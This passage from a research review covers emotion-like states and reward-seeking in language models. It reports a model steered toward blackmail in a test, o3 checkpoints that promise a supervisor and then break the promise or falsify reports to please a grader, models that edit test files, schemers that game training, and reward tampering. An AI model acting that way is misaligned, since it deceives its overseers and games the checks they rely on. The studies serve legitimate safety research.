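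Butlin considers two kinds of evaluation in game-playing programs. The Go program AlphaGo had a network that estimated how good possible future positions were, and these estimates influenced its next move. Leaving aside consciousness, he treats the estimates as candidates for valenced states because they evaluate something and feed into further processing. Some other programs directly output a value for each available action, and Butlin thinks these values are more like feelings of motivation because they come at the end of the process. His distinction resembles the one between liking and wanting, although an estimate of a future position seems closer to V than to an immediate reaction.

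A 2024 report by Campero lists candidate computational indicators of conscious valenced experience. Williams sets consciousness aside and asks what pleasure and displeasure do. The easier requirements to meet are that an internal state be positive or negative, vary in strength and arise without prompting. A pleasant state should also motivate its owner to get more of whatever caused it or to prolong the feeling, and an unpleasant one should do the opposite. In people and animals, good and bad moods also bias attention, memory and judgement.

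The state must also belong to whoever is in it. Being sad is different from thinking a friend is sad or playing a sad character on stage.

### Emotion and valence in language models

Researchers at Anthropic, whose work Williams reviews, recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activity as it processed stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions. The dimension along which the resulting patterns varied most correlated strongly (0.81) with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Steering the model with the pattern for desperation made it more likely to blackmail someone in a test. But steering with the pattern for happiness or sadness made blackmail less likely, so the effect did not depend simply on whether the emotion was pleasant.

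The model also used the same patterns for its own replies, the user's feelings and fictional characters, so the patterns look more like concepts of emotions than the model's own emotions. The Anthropic researchers describe them as representations of emotion concepts, but still find it useful to say that the model has "functional emotions".

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, trained models to move through a maze containing emoji for a ruler, a card index and a receipt, chosen to avoid emotional associations. They rewarded one emoji, punished another and treated the third as nearly neutral. After training, the models' internal activity on the way to reward pointed in almost the opposite direction to their activity on the way to punishment. Steering the activity towards punishment made the models express doubt about their answers, repeatedly restart their reasoning and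 refuse more requests. The same pattern tracked whether answers to maths questions were right, and it was already present in models that had not been trained on the maze.

This comes closer than the value neurons to an estimate that guides behaviour, because changing it affects whether a model continues or starts again. Han and colleagues interpret it as an estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals. Williams points out that people can track that without pleasure, as a calm chess player does. Han also doubts that the models came to like the rewarded emoji outside the maze, though the team did not study this rigorously.

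Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wellbeing*, relied mainly on models' self-reports. They showed a model two conversations, presented as if it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it happier. The answers were consistent enough to place the conversations on a single scale. Models also tended to end conversations that ranked low on that scale, although Williams notes that this tendency was much stronger in some models than in others. A model that has learned to treat some topics as inappropriate might both report sadness about them and end the conversation, even if it has no state resembling displeasure.

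*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) tested models' choices instead of asking about their feelings. A model wrote descriptions of two places with meaningless names. The researchers then had it process the finished text again, while steering it towards a positive or negative state during the passages about one place. They then turned the steering off and asked the model where it would like to continue. It tended to favour a place paired with positive steering and avoid one paired with negative steering, though the text was identical each time. The effect was robust in five of seven models.

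In one family of models, the pattern of activity already existed before the models learned from examples of preferred and rejected answers, but the effect was almost absent. So this training seems to have linked an existing representation of good and bad to the models' choices.

The effect was about as strong when the text described visits by someone called Maya instead of the model. Steering also changed the model's predictions about a person who had never visited either place. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steering mainly gave the place a value that would apply to anyone choosing. In the terms used for the brain, such a value is closer to V than to liking, even though the result looks like an animal returning to a place where it felt good.

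Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether a model acts to change its own state. One model could use a tool to cancel the steering, and did so on about 35 percent of turns under strong negative steering, compared with about 7 percent when steered with random patterns. It did not seek positive steering significantly more often than a model that had received no steering.

This looks like taking a painkiller, but the negative steering was still on when the model chose to cancel it, and might have made the model more likely to undo or reject things in general. The model could also see the text it had written under steering, and might have reset itself because that text looked wrong.

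All of these results are harder to interpret as liking than newborns' unlearned reactions to sugar, because a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text how people write and act when they are happy or miserable. Even the pattern in the maze experiment, which used neutral emoji, was already present in a model that had only learned to predict text.

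## Tests of whether trained models pursue reward

A pattern inside a model that tracks success or pleasantness doesn't show what the model is trying to achieve, and often neither does the model's behaviour during training. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list, and the grader runs tests to check that it works. A model that aims to help the user will write a working program, and so will a model that aims only to satisfy the grader. The two models act differently only when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, or when the model believes it does.

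A model's written reasoning is also ambiguous evidence of whether it seeks reward. A model that writes that some step will earn more reward may be seeking reward, but Turner points out that it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else. A model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them.

### Motives that training can favour equally

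Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that several quite different motives could lead a model to earn the highest possible reward in training. They treat a network as a collection of patterns that influence its actions, such as one that makes a robot grab nearby rubbish. Training strengthens a pattern if the actions it produces earn reward.

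Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a learned model. An agent that pursues reward will do as well as possible on both. An agent with a long-term goal, such as filling the world with paperclips, will do the same if it realizes that it must do well in training for developers to use it. Researchers call such an agent a schemer. A patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing every test and writing in the style the learned model scores highly, could produce the same behaviour without any thought of reward. An agent that cares only about correct programs will do slightly worse if some tests are faulty, as with the grader that had recorded five wrong answers, but the trained model could still be such an agent.

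Mallen and Shlegeris also describe considerations that favour different motives. A patchwork may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of grader. Scheming can arise from a huge variety of long-term goals, which might make it more likely. But a schemer also has to work out why reward serves its goal, and training might remove this extra step because it never makes a difference. Nobody knows how much weight each consideration deserves, so their model is more useful for explaining why high scores can't identify a motive than for predicting which motive training will produce.

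### Aims close to reward

Even an agent that pursues something like reward could have one of several aims. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, in which Mallen develops the idea further, distinguishes these:

| Aim | A choice that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| High reward on the current episode | Taking a large reward now, even if developers will respond by retraining the model |
| High return on the current action | Accepting a lower total for the episode if this action gets more credit |
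| Influence on how the deployed model behaves | Giving up reward now in order to be deployed |

An episode is a set of actions that share a reward. The return on an action is the reward that follows it, with later rewards discounted. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 3 now and 5 at the next step, or 6 now and 1 at the next step. The first option has the higher total, 8 against 7. But if the discount factor γ is 0.5, the returns are 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 and 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5, so an agent that maximizes only this return will take the second.

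Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an answer. Without discounting, the return on every action then equals the reward on the episode, so pursuing either one leads to the same choices.

In policy-gradient training, the return determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces an action, so seeking a high return is close to seeking to be reinforced. That seems an odd aim for someone buying pizza, but it is less odd for a language model, which may have read about how its training works.

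Developers could try to detect the first aim with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They give a model control of its own training inside an isolated system, tell it truthfully what they are doing, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about reward on the current episode should do so, even if it expects the developers to reject it afterwards, while one that wants to influence its deployed successor should refuse.

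The test works only if the model believes the offer. Training models to refuse such offers may teach them to distrust honest tests, or may favour models that want to be deployed and therefore hide their aims.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders and measured how much the models' behaviour changed. The study was by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

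Telling a model in its prompt what the grader rewards is an unreliable way to test whether it pursues reward, because capable models may recognize the test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice, so its answer alone would have looked like loyalty to users.

The researchers instead trained models on invented documents, a method called synthetic document finetuning. A typical experiment went like this:

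1. They chose a feature of computer code that a programmer can reasonably write either way. For example, a Python program can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension.
2. They generated thousands of memos, articles and other documents describing a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions but users prefer loops. A second set described the opposite preferences.
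3. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

Suppose the copy that believes the grader rewards comprehensions uses them 70 percent of the time, and the other copy uses them 40 percent of the time. The gap is 30 percentage points in the direction of the grader's preference. If the model followed users' preferences instead, the gap would be negative.

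The documents described what graders and users preferred, but not how AI models behaved, because a model might have imitated any behaviour it read about. The researchers gave the grader and users opposite preferences because, in early trials, the documents described only one party's preference and models drew conclusions about the others. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favoured comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must want them too. A helpful model might similarly assume that users like whatever the grader rewards, which is harder to do if it has learned that they disagree.

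The researchers repeated the procedure with two other features of code, and with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law in place of users. They combined the results using log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the fraction of programs that contain the feature. This adjusts for the limited room a feature has to increase when nearly every program already contains it. A rise from 50 to 54 percent changes the odds from 1 to about 1.2, while a rise from 95 to 99 percent changes them from 19 to 99.

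### Models with known aims

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For example, when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, the grader-pleasing version showed an 81-point gap in the grader's favour.

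The method did less well with the user-pleasing version on three other sets of tasks, where the result slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to the original model already leaning towards the grader and to this version having learned its new aim least well. That is plausible, since training had moved the gap in the users' direction. But the check was meant to find out whether the method is biased towards the grader, and this result leaves some doubt.

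Comparisons between versions of a model are more trustworthy than the gap between grader and user in any single version. If the documents about graders happened to be more persuasive than those about users, every version would favour the grader, but this wouldn't explain why one favoured it more than another.

### Results from o3

The researchers then tested four saved copies, or checkpoints, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

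On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever party the grader disagreed with. When the disagreement was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, how much the checkpoints favored one over the other changed much less, so the later checkpoints were not simply more responsive to anyone's preferences. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but smaller and less certain on the other two.

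A further experiment replaced code style with honesty. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
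|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. In one example, the late checkpoint's reasoning noted that the leadership wanted honesty, considered how the grader would score it, and ended with a plan to make the promise and break it. The gap was also much larger in the late checkpoint on a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports.

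The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any of the documents, so they did not make an honest model dishonest. It mostly stopped after seeing documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty. Worryingly, this implies that its honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

### Models that learned to exploit tests

Redwood Research supplied two models for another comparison. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks and rewarded any program that passed the tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

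Such a model might have learned only that particular trick, without a general tendency to pursue what the grader rewards. To check, Højmark and colleagues used the same documents about code style, which never mentioned the trick. On short Python tasks with comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to edit tests. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

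This is good evidence that learning to exploit tests can make a model more responsive to its grader in general. But the effect varies a lot between models. The rise in Kimi K2.5 may have been small partly because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and didn't suit a model from another company.

### What the gap measures

In these experiments, the two copies had the same training history until they read different documents, so the change in belief is the most likely reason they behaved differently. The results are therefore evidence about whether a model seeks reward, and not just about how reward has shaped it.

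Other explanations are possible. Training on documents can change a model in unintended ways, and the researchers did not broadly compare the models on unrelated tasks before and after this training. Models also sometimes failed to recall the new information while working, so a small gap doesn't show that a model is indifferent to its grader. Most of the tasks were short programming problems, and the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run.

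The method also can't distinguish a reward-seeker, which wants the grader's approval for its own sake, from a model that wants it for another purpose, such as a schemer trying to avoid changes to its goals. Both would side with the grader. A model might also do so because it regards the grader as the best authority on good code. That would be a reasonable mistake about comprehensions, but it doesn't explain well why a model would break a promise while recalling that the leadership wanted honesty.

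### Internal representations of the grader

Anthropic has looked for signs that its models think about graders without writing those thoughts down. It used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports examining 50 randomly chosen tokens in each of tens of thousands of training episodes. In about 5 percent of episodes, the descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned one.

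In 0.5 percent of all episodes, the activity seemed to involve adapting an answer to exploit the grader. This figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, where such thoughts are less surprising. Anthropic calls the evidence preliminary and doesn't consider the rates precise, because the tool can invent details and another language model judged its descriptions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, goes further by testing whether such activity affects behaviour. The researchers studied a different version of the model in coding tasks. Awareness of graders grew during training, mainly in tasks where the model had more opportunity to exploit a language-model grader. Most of this awareness seemed to be only a belief that a grader existed.

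The researchers then used steering to weaken the activity associated with graders. The model became less likely to praise its own conduct, announce that it had followed instructions or present minor decisions as matters of judgement. Its reward for these behaviours also fell. The content of its programs changed little, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

This shows that representing a grader can help produce behaviour that earns reward, but not that the model was trying to earn it. The representation might instead act as a cue, triggering habits of presentation that training had strengthened whenever a grader was likely to be present. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could change what the model believes the grader likes, as in the o3 experiments, and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

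The activity was less common when Anthropic's staff used the model for real work, so some habits learned for graders may fade outside training. But when the researchers made training prompts look more like real use, the habits declined much more than the model's awareness of graders did, so something besides that awareness must have contributed to the habits.

### Turner's stricter test

By Turner's definition, a reward optimizer must reliably give up its task for reward. A model that writes comprehensions because the grader scores them higher doesn't meet this requirement, since its program still works.

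Some of the o3 results come closer. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but a note in the prompt showed that the grader would reward even numbers. A late checkpoint deliberately ignored the user's request. Højmark and colleagues picked this example because it was striking. Across tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of attempts.

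In the promise experiment, the model also had to choose between the task and reward. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it kept its promise 91 percent of the time and left the task undone. This looks like choosing reward over the task, but the model might also have cared about honesty, especially after reading so many documents about it. To show that the model pursues reward, the same choice would have to appear in many kinds of task, including ones where giving up the task served no other value.

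Turner has also specified what would refute his prediction that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer. A model would have to choose reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time in a wide range of situations, without being told to maximize reward or trained on examples of doing so. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by altering the code that calculates it or deceiving whatever assigns it. Finding an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, wouldn't count.

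That last requirement makes the prediction easier to check but is stricter than his definition. A model that consistently abandoned its task for reward, without tampering with the reward signal, would be a reward optimizer by his definition but wouldn't refute the prediction.

The models that edited test files are a borderline case, since the tests determined their reward. But they had been rewarded for these edits in training, so they might have been repeating an action that had worked before. If a model tampered with its reward in a way it had not practised, that would be stronger evidence that it pursues reward.

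In a 2024 experiment, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery, and then gave it an opportunity to change the code that calculated its reward. Turner counted only 8 trials out of about 33,000 in which the model altered its reward, and he takes this as support for his prediction.

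The experiment is evidence that this model had little interest in primary reward, r, as a number to increase by any available means. It is weaker evidence about whether the model wanted a grader's approval, much as a student can care about good marks without wanting to break into the school's computer. The model might also have wanted a higher number but failed to notice the opportunity, or expected to be caught. The experiment used a model from 2024, and the o3 results suggest that more reinforcement learning can make a model care more about its grader.
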